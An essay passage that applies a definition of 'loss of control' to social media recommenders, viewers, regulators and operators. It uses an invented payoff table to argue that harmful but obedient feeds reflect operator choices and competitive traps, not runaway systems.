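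For Chin and colleagues, being in control requires a goal, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and parts whose goals fit together. The viewer who plans to stop at eleven has a goal, but her impulsive and deliberating selves have conflicting goals, and she has little power to change what the app offers. In Mozilla's study, pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of bad recommendations. By this definition, she has lost control of her evenings if she regularly fails to stop, though she keeps control at a higher level as long as she can still delete the app.

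The public intervenes through law, which is powerful but slow. More than two years after opening proceedings against TikTok, the Commission had accused the company several times but had not fined it. Chin and colleagues add that a group can lose control because its members can't come together to choose a goal. Instagram's student users were in roughly this position. Just under half would have paid for everyone to deactivate, so the group had no agreed goal.

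The operator also has less control than it seemed to. An operator that wants viewers to be glad of the time they spent needs some way to measure whether they are. If it measures minutes precisely but barely measures regret, it has full control over how long people watch but little over whether they are glad they did.

An obvious objection is that a person who can't keep to a diet has also lost control by this definition. Chin and colleagues accept such cases and say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly treats loss of control as a matter of degree that can build up through drift and dependency. It also quotes an AI policy practitioner who complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena. The complaint is fair when the term is used alone, since applying it to both a missed bedtime and human extinction will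 mislead some people, but it is weaker when the speaker specifies who has lost control of what.

### An operator that can't change course

Dependency is a more serious worry about operators than about software. A company might be able to change its objective at any time but be unable to afford the change. Lerman writes that structural incentives make misalignment "the path of least resistance" for any platform competing for attention. Chin and colleagues cite similar work by Kulveit and others, who argue that incentives could gradually pull the economy, culture and states away from what people want.

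An example with two invented video companies shows how this could happen. The managers of each company care about both profit and how their viewers spend their evenings. The table shows one company's results, scored by its managers' values. The other company is in the same position.

| | Rival keeps maximising watch time | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps maximising watch time | 10 | 14 |
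| Company stops | 7 | 12 |

If one company stops alone, its viewers drift to the rival. Each company therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, and both end up with 10 when they could have had 12. The companies are in the same trap as the students. Each has full control of its recommender, but neither can reach the result they both prefer on its own, so by Chin and colleagues' definition neither controls that result.

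A law that made both companies stop would give them what they wanted. Companies that are really trapped should therefore welcome rules that also bind their rivals. If an operator opposes every such rule, it probably prefers things as they are, though it may have honest objections to how a particular rule is drafted.

How constrained real operators are depends on how much a change would hurt their business, and the evidence suggests that they can make modest changes. YouTube's move away from clicks in 2012 and its demotion of tabloid-style videos both hurt its figures at first, but neither did lasting damage. Lerman cites large field experiments that reduced polarisation a little without a substantial loss of engagement. A bigger change, to roughly chronological feeds, cut time spent on Facebook by 20%, and managers of a company that depends on advertising might lose their jobs if they chose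 it.

Thezvi thinks that companies lack the will to align feeds with their users, since everyone knows how to do it far better and why companies don't. This overstates what anyone knows about users' reflective interests, but it fits the easier improvements, such as buttons that work. OpenAI's conduct suggests that competition explains only part of the problem. On 30 September 2025, the company launched a social media app, Sora, while saying that it was worried about doomscrolling and addiction (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*). OpenAI had no earlier social network to protect, so dependence on revenue from a feed doesn't explain why it entered the business.

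It is therefore usually wrong to call a harmful but obedient recommender "out of control". The phrase implies that nobody could have stopped it, a belief that suits the company running it. It also suggests the wrong remedies, because an off switch and closer monitoring by the operator don't help when the operator is content with the results. The phrase would fit better if the dismayed Mark repeatedly changed the objective and the polarisation continued anyway. If he has never tried, the recommender is under his control, and its viewers are the people who lack control over it.
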